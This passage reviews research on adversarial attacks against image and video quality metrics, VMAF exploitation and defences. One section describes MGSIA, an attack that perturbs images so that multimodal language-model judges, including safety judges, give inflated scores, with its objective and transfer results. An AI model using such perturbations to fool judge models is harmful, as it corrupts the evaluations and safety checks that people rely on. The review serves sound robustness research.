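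Cropping can make an attack fail without making the metric less sensitive to small changes. The gradient is zero outside the crop, so the attack doesn't change those pixels. If the metric picks a different crop when it scores the attacked image, as HyperIQA can because it crops at random, much of the perturbation falls outside the new crop. Random crops overlap less in larger images, since a 224-by-224 crop covers 56% of one of the benchmark's small photographs but only 2.4% of a Full HD frame. An attacker who knows the metric crops at random could average the gradient over many crops to make a perturbation that works in most of them.

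When a metric shrinks a Full HD frame to 224 by 224, each new pixel replaces about 41 old ones. If the metric averages them, a ready-made pattern of fine dots mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can compute the gradient through the resizing step can move all 41 pixels in the same direction, so in principle the averaging doesn't weaken the attack.

Attacking without gradients is one way to tell real robustness from hidden gradients, since a metric that withstands attacks only because its gradient is useless should then fail. The Moscow benchmark can't separate the two because all nine of its attacks rely on gradients, at least in training. The random search by Ran and colleagues needs only scores, and in their printed examples it raises one image's score from 3.44 to 9.72 and lowers another's from 8.52 to 0.25. Running it on MANIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and HyperIQA would be a good test of how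 much of those metrics' lead comes from real robustness.

### A later test with tighter limits on visible change

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (2025), also from Moscow State University, tested seven metrics with a new attack, FM-GOAT. The attack removes the parts of the score's gradient that would change mean squared error, SSIM or LPIPS, and puts most of its changes in areas of fine detail. In a study with over 350 people, viewers found its changes less noticeable than those of four other attacks.

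The researchers attacked 1,000 small photographs from the first benchmark, using the strongest attack that kept each image within a limit, such as an SSIM of at least 0.99. Under that limit, the attacks raised PaQ-2-PiQ scores by 14.6% of the metric's range and MDTVSFA scores by 14.9%, the smallest gains of the seven metrics. TReS, LinearityIQA and CLIPIQA+ were the least stable. At a fixed attack strength on another photo set, KonIQ-10k, the gain was 10% for PaQ-2-PiQ and 74% for TReS.

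PaQ-2-PiQ leads here but was 11th of 15 on mean gain in the first benchmark. Most of the difference comes from the kind of attack. In the first benchmark, PaQ-2-PiQ did badly against two of the three universal patterns, but it was fourth against I-FGSM and second when the squared error was fixed. FM-GOAT also takes several steps and limits the damage to the picture, so the two tests agree fairly well about PaQ-2-PiQ where their methods are similar.

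Results are less consistent for CLIP-based metrics. CLIP-IQA was the most resistant to most iterated attacks in a 2024 test, but CLIPIQA+ was among the least resistant metrics in a 2025 test. Unlike CLIP-IQA, CLIPIQA+ learns its prompts from rated images, and the version tested used a transformer instead of an older kind of image network. Either difference could explain the weaker result, as could the new attack used in 2025. Whatever the cause, a good result for one version of a metric is weak evidence that the next version will resist attacks.

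A metric can gain little under attack and still change how it ranks images. On KonIQ-10k, PaQ-2-PiQ and MDTVSFA gained little, but their scores after the attack correlated poorly with their original scores. In the tests that limited visible change, TReS and TOPIQ gained a lot but mostly kept images in the same order. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the SEGA attack. On KonIQ-10k, it moved LIQE's scores about four times as far as LinearityIQA's but disturbed the two rankings about equally.

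Whether small score gains or correct rankings matter more depends on how people use the metric. If one competitor out of 20 inflates its score, a metric that attacks can raise only slightly limits the damage. If all 20 do it, correct rankings matter more.

The ranking changed again with resolution. On 24 Full HD videos, LinearityIQA and HyperIQA were the most robust, and PaQ-2-PiQ no longer led. The researchers suggest that LinearityIQA and HyperIQA reduce the resolution at some stage, which weakens the attack. In the first benchmark, too, the most robust metrics on Full HD video differed from those on small images.

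They also suggest that smaller, simpler networks may be harder to attack because they give the attacker fewer routes from input to score. The first benchmark gives little support for this, since the two metrics with the smallest mean gains were NIMA, which has 2.2 million parameters, and MANIQA, which has 136 million.

### BRISQUE, NIQE and MUSIQ

Neither Moscow paper tested BRISQUE, NIQE or MUSIQ, although AMI-FGSM used NIQE to set its budget. According to the university's website for the first benchmark (MSU, 2023), the team added 23 metrics in September 2024, including full-reference ones, and the benchmark now has over 40. The paper on this benchmark therefore covers fewer than half of its current metrics, and MSU's list of participants still includes only the original 15.

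In an attack that Zhang and colleagues checked with human viewers, BRISQUE's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to between 0.10 and 0.20.

Although its ranking suffered, BRISQUE's scores were steadier than those of the deep network UNIQUE, with an average robustness score of 0.49 against 0.14. Zhang and colleagues think that UNIQUE's many parameters let it overfit the rating datasets. These numbers aren't comparable with the Moscow ones, because the attack was stronger in some ways (up to 200 steps per image) but its changes had to be much less visible.

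The changes that fooled BRISQUE were mainly in smooth and textured areas, where the locally normalised brightness values it measures are easy to alter. NIQE uses the same kind of values, so it probably has a similar weakness. NIQE's gradients are awkward to train on, but they don't offer much protection, since a competition team has trained on an approximation of NIQE with usable gradients.

The most relevant evidence on MUSIQ comes from Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues, who found that plain tuning on it left structured noise in their images. This shows that an optimiser can find patterns that raise MUSIQ's score, but not whether MUSIQ is easier or harder to attack than MANIQA or CLIP-IQA.

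### Multimodal language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models that accept images to judge pictures, and these models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judging methods, six for image quality and five for safety, on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

"Quality" here mostly means how well a picture matches the text prompt that produced it. The team took 750 images that DALL-E 3 had made from known prompts and tried ten ways of raising their scores, from blur and noise to optimised perturbations with a budget of 8/255. One of the simplest was to write the prompt faintly across the picture, which raised LLaVA's score by 7.9 points out of 100 with one of the methods.

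The strongest was their own attack, MGSIA. It first has a language model break the prompt into yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains a certain object. It then takes 100 gradient steps to find the change $\delta$ to the image $v$ that minimises

$$-\underset{q}{\text{mean}}\,\log P(\text{Yes} \mid v+\delta, q) \;+\; \lambda\,\underset{p}{\text{mean}}\,\big\|h(v+\delta, p)-\mu_p\big\|^2$$

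The first term makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" to each question $q$. In the second term, $h$ is the model's internal state just before it answers the judging prompt $p$, and $\mu_p$ is the average of that state over unattacked images that scored highly. The table shows the average scores before and after MGSIA.

| Judging method | How the model produces the score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
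|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | probability of "Yes" to one question | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| DSG | answers to several yes/no questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| TIFA | yes/no and multiple-choice answers | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 |
| VIEScore | a written rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | a written rating | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
| "Fooling" | a written rating | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 |

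The scores started high, so the rise in points understates the effect. DSG with LLaVA gained 10.7 of a possible 12.6 points.

The attack worked much better when it targeted simple "Yes" answers than when it targeted the rating itself. When images were optimised to make LLaVA write a top score such as "100.0", VQAScore fell by 1.6 points. The internal-state term added less than half a point on each of the five quality methods for which the paper reports results without it, so nearly all the effect came from targeting "Yes" answers.

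LLaVA's written ratings look robust, especially with VIEScore, but they barely change when the pictures are really damaged. Blurring the pictures changed them by less than a point, while it lowered Qwen's written ratings by 7 to 12 points. A metric that gave every picture the same score would be impossible to attack, but useless. The same caution applies to the Moscow benchmark, because it doesn't measure whether a metric's scores were accurate to begin with.

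The attack also worked on larger models of the same family. Images optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen raised the scores of the 32-billion version by 4 to 11 points. On OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are not public, the three written ratings rose by only 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, but random noise alone changed Qwen's ratings by up to 0.8, so the GPT-5 results suggest instead that the attack failed on that model.

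These results apply only indirectly to the judges used in image restoration. A super-resolution judge compares the output with a small input and checks for noise, blur and invented detail, so questions about objects in a prompt may not affect it in the same way. Some of the perturbations may also be visible at a budget of 8 levels.

Wang and colleagues did not test Q-Align, DeQA-Score or Q-Insight, which are language-model metrics trained to rate image quality. They did test two safety judges trained from LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and images optimised on the general models raised the judges' scores by 34 and 27 points. Specialised training therefore gave little protection when the attacker had a related public model, which is a reason to doubt that it would protect the quality metrics.

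## Does comparing with the original image prevent exploitation?

Comparing the output with the original image makes a metric harder to exploit, but how much harder depends on what the metric compares. A network can raise PSNR only by moving its output closer to the original. Metrics that compare deep features are much easier to exploit, because very different images can have nearly the same features. A few full-reference metrics can even score an over-sharpened image above the original.

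### Why PSNR is hard to cheat

Antsiferova and colleagues point out that changing any pixel of an original lowers its PSNR. The output of an enhancement network already differs from the original, so some changes will raise its PSNR, but there is a strict limit on how much. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) behaves like an ordinary distance, so the triangle inequality applies. For an output $x$, an original $I$ and a change $\delta$,

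$$\big|\text{RMSE}(x+\delta, I) - \text{RMSE}(x, I)\big| \le \text{RMS}(\delta)$$

If an output has an error of 10 brightness levels, shifting every pixel value by one level can reduce the error to 9 at best, which raises the PSNR from 28.1 to 29.0 dB. This requires every shift to be towards the original, so the gain comes from a small but real repair. In the earlier worked example of a no-reference metric, shifts of the same size moved the score by 15% of its range without repairing anything.

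No bound of this kind links LPIPS or DISTS scores to pixels in a useful way.

### Different images with nearly the same features

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, which also proposes a sturdier version of LPIPS, looked for images that LPIPS treats as close to a photograph $a$ although people can see they are not. They took an unrelated photograph $b$ and solved

$$\min_x \|x-b\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(a,x) \le \varepsilon$$

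where $\varepsilon$ is the LPIPS distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. On 30 photographs, the resulting images had about 16 times the pixel error of the noisy copy and often looked completely different from $a$, yet their LPIPS distance from $a$ was no larger.

The reverse also worked. Changes that were hard to see pushed the LPIPS distance up to three times the average distance between two unrelated photographs.

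Kettunen and colleagues then measured how fast the LPIPS distance grows when an image changes slightly in different directions. On 64-by-64 images, it grew about 110 million times faster in the most sensitive direction than in the least sensitive one. For small changes, the distance grows with the square of the change's size, so a change in the least sensitive direction could be about 10,000 times larger than one in the most sensitive direction and produce the same LPIPS distance.

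They give two likely reasons. LPIPS compares only features from inside a neural network, not the pixels themselves. The networks it uses also apply max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small group. If a group holds 9, 5, 2 and 1, the 5, 2 and 1 can change to any values below 9 without affecting the layers above.

LPIPS may also tolerate changes in brightness. According to Antsiferova and colleagues, optimising LPIPS makes images brighter, which could be harmful in medical imaging. They credit this finding to Kettunen and colleagues, but the main text of that group's paper, *E-LPIPS*, reports no such shift. The LPIPS formula suggests how it could happen. It scales the list of activations at each position to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). A change that increases all the activations at a position by the same factor therefore doesn't affect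 the distance. Brightening an image does this only approximately, so the shift is plausible but needs better evidence.

### Invisible changes that reverse a judgement

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attack can reverse a full-reference metric's ranking of two images. They used 12,227 sets of small images, each with an original and two distorted versions. In every set, all five viewers had picked the same version as closer to the original. The attack perturbed the version that the metric scored as closer until the metric scored the other one as closer.

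The table shows the share of judgements each attack reversed, counting only sets where the metric had agreed with the viewers. L2 is pixel error, so it ranks images the same way PSNR does. WaDIQaM-FR is a deep network trained on human ratings, and AlexNet and VGG are the networks that supply LPIPS's features.

| Metric | Agreed with viewers | One gradient step, up to 6 levels | Up to 30 steps, within 4 levels | One pixel changed |
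|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with viewers most often, but an attack using only the metric's scores could usually reverse its ranking by changing one pixel. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel counted for more than it would in a photograph. Ghildyal and Liu judged visibility by eye, without a viewer study, and some of the single-pixel changes may have been noticeable.

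L2 is less exploitable than these figures suggest. The attack makes a good picture score worse, and moving a picture away from the original should increase its L2 distance. The rankings reversed where the two versions already had similar pixel errors. To improve the worse picture's score instead, an attacker would have to move it towards the original. The experiment by Kettunen and colleagues shows that an LPIPS score can be improved without doing this.

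Ghildyal and Liu also tested whether attacks made for one metric fool others. They attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS with stAdv, a method that moves pixels very slightly sideways. This reversed 4,658 judgements. They discarded the cases where the change was more visible and scored the images in the remaining 2,726 with other metrics.

Moving pixels alone reversed only 4% of L2's judgements and 6% of DISTS's, but 31% of PIM's, a metric designed to tolerate small shifts. Adding 20 gradient steps against LPIPS raised the share to 12% for L2, 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. Perturbations made for one full-reference metric therefore transfer to others fairly often, especially between versions of LPIPS.

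Resisting attacks made for other metrics does not make a metric robust. WaDIQaM-FR changed only 11% of its judgements under the combined attack, one of the lowest shares, but an attack using its own gradients reversed practically all of them. For DISTS, twenty gradient steps computed on LPIPS reversed 24% of judgements, slightly more than the direct attack did. One possible reason is that the transferred images came from sets where LPIPS was easy to fool, and these may have been closer calls for DISTS too. The direct attack on DISTS may also have been weak.

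### What full-reference losses do to pictures

When Ding and colleagues trained networks on 11 full-reference metrics, the best metric depended on the task. Viewers preferred the images from networks trained on MS-SSIM and mean absolute error for denoising, and on LPIPS and DISTS for deblurring, super-resolution and compression.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to the different demands of each task. A denoising network has to separate noise from detail, and a loss that favours smooth results helps with that. Networks trained with LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it can pass for fine texture. In the other tasks, the network has to replace detail missing from the input, and a loss that favours smooth results leaves the picture blurred.

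Most of the other metrics produced faults of their own:

- FSIM, VSI and GMSD caused ringing, meaning false ripples beside edges. All three rely heavily on edge strength, so a network can satisfy them with false edges of the right strength.
- VIF exaggerated local contrast.
- GMSD made denoised pictures too dark, presumably because it ignores local brightness.
- NLPD, which imitates early stages of human vision, gave a compressed picture a red tint.
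- CW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, laid a repeating pattern over a compressed picture.

The networks started from weights trained on mean absolute error, so these faults came from the later training on the metrics, even though the original image was available throughout.

Ding and colleagues also had each metric rank the 11 networks for each task and compared its ranking with the viewers'. LPIPS and DISTS reached correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 on deblurring, super-resolution and compression. None of the other nine metrics exceeded 0.60 on any task. So LPIPS ranked trained networks fairly well, even though a direct attack fools it easily. It can also help when combined with other losses. For example, adding it faded most of the coloured dots that no-reference losses had caused.

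LPIPS is not always a safe loss. Kettunen and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and enlarge images, and found that plain LPIPS sometimes led to strange results with certain network designs.

### Do the best judges make the best losses?

*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with six metrics that differ in how well they predict human ratings. All six use the DISTS formula but take their features from different networks. Five of the networks were trained on large image collections, and the sixth is an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The metric built on the untrained network agreed least with human ratings on every test.

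The team first trained SwinIR, a super-resolution network, on absolute pixel error for 100,000 steps. They then trained it for another 400,000 steps with each metric as the loss, either alone or combined with pixel error, an adversarial loss, or both. They judged the results by rescaling the scores of four no-reference metrics (MANIQA, LIQE, DeQA-Score and VisualQuality-R1) to a common range and averaging them. On this average, the network trained only on pixel error scored 52.0 and the original photographs scored 64.4.

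| Second-stage loss | VGG-16, random | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP-ViT | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 58.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 42.0 | 57.9 |
| Metric and pixel error | 57.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| Metric and adversarial loss | 55.7 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| All three | 57.9 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

The random network, used alone, was the second-best of the six losses. The DISTS formula keeps enough information that the score is perfect only when the output equals the original, and random features still register most differences. An enhancement model that lowers this loss must therefore move its output towards the original, even if the metric poorly predicts which of two flawed images looks better.

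Zhang and colleagues conclude that a metric that measures quality accurately is not reliably a good loss, particularly with adversarial training. Their figures support a narrower claim, that a loss needs some accuracy but more accuracy made little difference beyond a certain level. With an adversarial loss, the five trained networks scored within half a point of each other, while the random one did about six points worse.

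No viewers rated these pictures, which is a serious limitation in a study of what looks good. Zhang and colleagues avoided full-reference metrics because a network trained on one would have an unfair advantage, but no-reference metrics can share biases with a loss too. With CLIP-ViT features and pixel error in the loss, SwinIR got the highest LIQE score in its row (66.1) but ranked last on both MANIQA and VisualQuality-R1, the kind of disagreement that the average hides. LIQE is built on CLIP, so it probably overrated that network.

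The study also ran the reverse experiment, training quality metrics that started from networks that had learned to tell outputs from originals during adversarial training. With VGG-16, these metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 when starting from random weights and 0.85 when starting from weights trained to recognise objects. Adversarial networks are evidently good at suppressing artefacts during training without learning much that helps in rating images.

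### Changing an image before compressing it

Comparisons of codecs, the programs that compress images or video, normally use full-reference metrics because the uncompressed original is always available. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, showed that a developer can exploit these metrics by altering the picture before compression.

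They trained a small network with 32,707 weights for each of four metrics: LPIPS, DISTS, VIF and HaarPSI, which compares wavelet coefficients. During training, the network alters an image, a differentiable imitation of JPEG compresses it, and the metric compares the compressed image with the untouched original. The gradient flows back through all these steps. After training on 11,000 images, each network works on any picture, as the attack network FACPA does.

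On 1,500 test images at a very low JPEG quality, the preprocessing improved the DISTS score in 94% of cases, LPIPS in 98%, HaarPSI in 83% and VIF in 100%. It also improved scores with ordinary JPEG software, though the gains were smaller. The team then showed pairs of compressed images, with and without preprocessing, to 531 people.

| Metric | Average gain with ordinary JPEG | Metric chose the preprocessed image | People chose it |
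|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 18.9% | 90% | 32% |
| DISTS | 6.3% | 74% | 22% |
| HaarPSI | 2.0% | 58% | 18% |
| VIF | 20.4% | 76% | 1% |

The viewers saw only a few image pairs, so the exact percentages may not hold for other pictures. But most viewers disagreed with each of the four metrics, which is good evidence that the preprocessing lowered the quality people saw. The tests also fixed JPEG's quality setting rather than the file size, so a real codec comparison would have to count any extra bytes the altered pictures took up.

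PSNR and SSIM scores usually got worse, which exposed the manipulation. DISTS did not reveal preprocessing aimed at LPIPS, perhaps because the two metrics are built similarly.

*Unveiling the Limitations of Novel Image Quality Metrics* (Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin, 2023) extended the test to ten metrics, including ST-LPIPS and A-DISTS (later variants of LPIPS and DISTS) and the transformer-based AHIQ and IQT. Preprocessing significantly raised the scores of all ten, but in a study with 1,027 participants, perceived quality either fell or stayed the same.

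### VMAF and the reward for contrast

The most widely used metric with this problem is VMAF, which Netflix developed to measure the quality of streamed video. It uses a regression fitted to human ratings to combine VIF, DLM (a measure of lost detail) and a measure of motion into one score, normally between 0 and 100.

In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova and colleagues (2019) applied two filters to four videos before compressing them: unsharp masking, which sharpens the image, and histogram equalisation, which increases contrast by spreading out the brightness levels. They used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that raised VMAF without lowering SSIM much. On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. A video of a running crowd already had strong contrast, and sharpening it brought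 no gain.

No viewers rated the videos in this study, and some of the gain may reflect a real improvement. The bay video had the kind of flat colours that editors usually correct afterwards, so more contrast may have made it look better.

Some video encoders, including Google's libaom for the AV1 format, have a mode for raising VMAF. According to Siniukov and colleagues, libaom's developers reported that preprocessing cut the bit rate by 38% at the same VMAF score, while tuning the compression alone saved less than 5%. Most of the apparent saving therefore came from changing the picture rather than compressing it better.

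### Why an enhanced copy can beat its original

In a memo for Netflix, Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traces the effect to two of VMAF's components. VIF treats each small region of the output as a copy of the original multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise. In simplified form, with $S$ for the strength of the original's detail relative to the noise in human vision, and no other noise, the score for one region is

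$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2(1+g^2 S)}{\log_2(1+S)}$$

Compression usually blurs detail, so $g$ and the score are both below 1. Raising the contrast by half makes $g = 1.5$. If $S = 4$, the score is $\log_2 10 / \log_2 5 \approx 1.43$, higher than the 1 that a perfect copy would get.

DLM normally gives no extra credit for detail that is stronger than in the original. The exception is when horizontal and vertical detail grow in the same proportion, which DLM treats as a sign of contrast enhancement. Detail that grows from strength 10 to 15 then counts as 15 instead of 10.

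Netflix's alternative version, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), limits VIF's gain to at most 1 and DLM's detail to no more than the original's. Li's memo gives scores for one frame of a standard test video, before the final step that caps VMAF at 100.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
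| Compressed by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom in its VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

VMAF scores libaom's special mode higher than its ordinary mode and even the original, but NEG scores it lower than both. VMAF and NEG agreed about equally well with human ratings on two sets of compressed video, but neither set contained enhanced videos, so this result does not show which version measures the quality of enhanced videos better.

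Netflix kept both VMAF and NEG because they serve different purposes. Li argues that sharpening or added contrast can improve what viewers see, and that a metric for the whole system should reward these changes, although VMAF rewards them too much when the processing is overdone. A codec comparison is meant to measure compression alone. Testers cannot simply switch off the preprocessing that adds these enhancements, because it is hard to separate from the encoder, especially a proprietary one. NEG instead discounts the enhancement in the score.

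Neither version suits every enhancement network. The default version can overrate exaggerated contrast. NEG penalises a network for improving on a mediocre original, because its cap gives a region no extra credit for being better than the reference, whether or not viewers would agree that it is.

### The attack on VMAF NEG

Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) searched more widely for ways to raise both scores in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, using 618 videos. The most effective method for VMAF was a form of histogram equalisation that works region by region. Its median gain was 50% and its largest was 219%. The team started from uncompressed videos that already scored close to 100, so these gains must come from scores without the cut-off at 100. But the gains were similar on several videos that the team also compressed.

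The most effective method for raising NEG scores combined gamma correction, which changes the brightness of mid-tones, with unsharp masking. Although the cap reduced the problem, this method still raised the score by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% on 15 of 22 videos.

The formula suggests that this happens because NEG limits the gain to 1, but compression often pushes it below 1. If compression alone gives $g = 0.8$, a region with $S = 4$ scores about 0.79. Raising the contrast by a quarter before compression could restore both $g$ and the score to 1. A developer can therefore use extra contrast to make up for detail lost in compression, and the NEG score will rise as if the compression had improved.

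In the viewer study, 114 participants compared the originals of six videos with five processed versions. The processing raised VMAF by 46% on average, yet viewers preferred the original in 58% of comparisons. The combination that was most effective at exploiting NEG looked worst to them. Tone mapping, which adjusts brightness across the picture, was the most popular with viewers and also raised VMAF by 37 points on average. At least some of the processing that raised VMAF therefore also appealed to viewers, which supports Netflix's case for keeping a version of VMAF that rewards enhancement.

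*VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presented a new version of the metric. According to thenote.app's summary of the post, also titled *VMAF v1*, NEG is now on by default to preserve creative intent. A director may have wanted a scene to look soft or low in contrast, and an encoder no longer gets a higher score for sharpening it unless the tester switches NEG off.

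## Can quality metrics be made harder to exploit?

Several defences make quality metrics harder to exploit by greatly reducing how far a small perturbation can move a score. They also make a metric agree somewhat less with viewers or take longer to compute, and none works against every attack. It is less clear whether they make a metric safe to train on, because an enhancement network can make large changes as well as small ones.

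Netflix was able to protect VMAF by capping two of its components because the flaw was visible in their formulas. A learned metric has millions of weights and no single term to cap, so its developers have to change its training, inputs or architecture.

### Penalising the gradient

The largest shift a small perturbation can cause is roughly its budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so Liu and colleagues trained four no-reference metrics to keep that sum small. Adding the sum to the training loss directly would require differentiating a gradient, which is slow for large networks. They instead took a trial step of size $h$ along the gradient's sign $d$ and penalised the change in score:

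$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ratings}} + \gamma\left(\frac{f(x+h\,d)-f(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The table shows each metric without and with the penalty, under a one-step attack that raises low scores and lowers high ones. The step size was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Metric | Correlation with viewers, no attack | Shift in score under attack (points out of 100) | Correlation with viewers under attack |
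|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.90 → 0.86 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| MANIQA | 0.88 → 0.87 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.42 → 0.77 |
| DBCNN | 0.87 → 0.86 | 32.8 → 19.1 | −0.32 → 0.20 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.83 → 0.82 | 48.1 → 37.0 | −0.38 → −0.35 |

The penalty restored HyperIQA's ranking but left LinearityIQA's as bad as before. A stronger penalty generally makes scores steadier but reduces their agreement with viewers. A smaller trial step had a similar effect on DBCNN, cutting its shift from 19.1 to 7.4 points but lowering its correlation on unattacked images from 0.86 to 0.79.

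The penalty doesn't increase the time needed to score an image. Estimates of how much it increases training time for LinearityIQA range from 8% to more than 100%, depending on who ran the experiment.

### Adversarial training and the label problem

Adversarial training repeatedly alters images during training so that the metric misjudges them, and trains the metric to give those images the correct scores. The correct scores are uncertain, because an altered photograph may look slightly worse than the original and nobody can collect new ratings at every training step.

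In *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training*, Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of making up the missing label. One of the best multiplies the original rating $y$ by the structural similarity between the clean and perturbed images:

$$y' = y \cdot \text{SSIM}(x,\, x+\delta)$$

A photograph rated 60 whose perturbed copy has an SSIM of 0.95 gets a new label of 57. A similar rule based on PSNR was far too harsh because it would cut the rating by about 73% when every pixel value shifts by two levels, a change few people would notice.

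The harshest rule gave every perturbed image the lowest rating in the dataset. LinearityIQA then cut the scores of perturbed images drastically. This was excellent protection by one of the team's measures, which treats any fall in score as a success. The robustness score, which includes changes in both directions, dropped from 0.70 to 0.16.

The final method starts from a trained metric and continues training it on both clean and perturbed images, with a perturbation budget of two levels. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training, which uses only perturbed images and leaves their labels unchanged. Each cell gives the correlation with viewers' ratings on clean images, then the robustness score under a ten-step attack. Higher is better for both.

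| Metric | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Gradient penalty | Adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 1.49 | 0.93 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.73 |
| KonCept512 | 0.93 / 0.35 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 1.10 | 0.91 / 0.63 |
| HyperIQA | 0.89 / −0.17 | 0.78 / 1.38 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| WSP | 0.92 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.41 | 0.92 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.32 |

Chistyakova and colleagues say that their method resists attacks better than the gradient penalty, but under this attack that is true for only two of the four metrics. Ordinary adversarial training is more robust than their method on all four. The advantage of adjusted labels is that they reduce correlation by at most 0.02, while ordinary adversarial training reduces it by 0.03 to 0.12. Training took 1.2 to 3.8 times as long as without a defence, and scoring took no longer.

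The team also trained a fifth metric, LPIPS, and ran 16 other attacks on LinearityIQA. The defence helped against all of these attacks except AdvCF, which changes colours with a filter like those in photo-editing software. The training had used only noise-like perturbations, so it didn't cover colour changes.

### Filtering the image before scoring

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from an image before it is scored, without changing the metric. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, tried 16 purification filters against ten attacks on LinearityIQA. Flipping the image along both axes brought the score back to within 8% of its original value on average. Flipping doesn't affect how good the scene looks, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the metric's gradient.

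The DiffPure filter adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. It processed about three images a second, compared with 37 for flipping. It also blurred the pictures slightly, which lowered their scores. Sharpening them afterwards brought the scores a little closer to the originals.

Purification can distort a quality metric's score. A filter that removes adversarial noise may also remove the ordinary noise that the metric is supposed to penalise, and a filter that blurs the image adds a new fault. Classifiers can usually tolerate both the loss of ordinary noise and the added blur.

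Averaging over many random transformations is a related defence. E-LPIPS, the sturdier version of LPIPS by Kettunen and colleagues, transforms both images in the same random way, computes the LPIPS distance and averages over many transformations $T$:

$$d(x, x_0) = \underset{T}{\text{mean}}\;\text{LPIPS}\big(T(x),\, T(x_0)\big)$$

Averaging a metric's score over many random transformations mostly cancels the effect of a perturbation that works only at one exact alignment, but each score then requires many runs of the network. In training, a developer can draw just one random transformation per step, because the gradients average out over thousands of steps. An attacker can also average over the transformations, as with random crops.

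### When the attacker knows of the defence

*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of defences, testing 25 of them against 14 attacks on seven no-reference metrics, mostly using 1,000 photographs. In one set of tests, the attacker perturbed the image to exploit the metric alone, unaware that a filter would process the image first. In the other, the attacker computed gradients through both the filter and the metric.

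The table covers some of the 17 filters. The last three columns give the average rank correlation with viewers' ratings.

| Filter | Time per image | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Flip | 0.01 ms | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | 328 ms | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
| Differentiable JPEG | 27 ms | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Random noise | 32 ms | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
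| Real-ESRGAN | 6 ms | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Resize | 0.4 ms | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.5 ms | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| DiffPure | 2,627 ms | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Flipping the image works well as a defense only if the attacker doesn't know about it. When the attacker knew, the average shift in score rose from 10% of the metric's range to 88%. Against attackers who knew the defense, differentiable JPEG kept the highest correlation, and random rotation allowed the smallest shift, at 19%. The comparison doesn't include such an attack on ordinary JPEG, because ordinary JPEG has no usable gradient. An attacker could compute a gradient from the differentiable version, though, so the missing result doesn't show that ordinary JPEG is safe.

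Blur, which is meant to smooth away adversarial perturbations, did badly even against attackers who didn't know it was being used. It removed so much information about image quality that the metrics' scores matched viewers' judgments less closely than they did with no filter.

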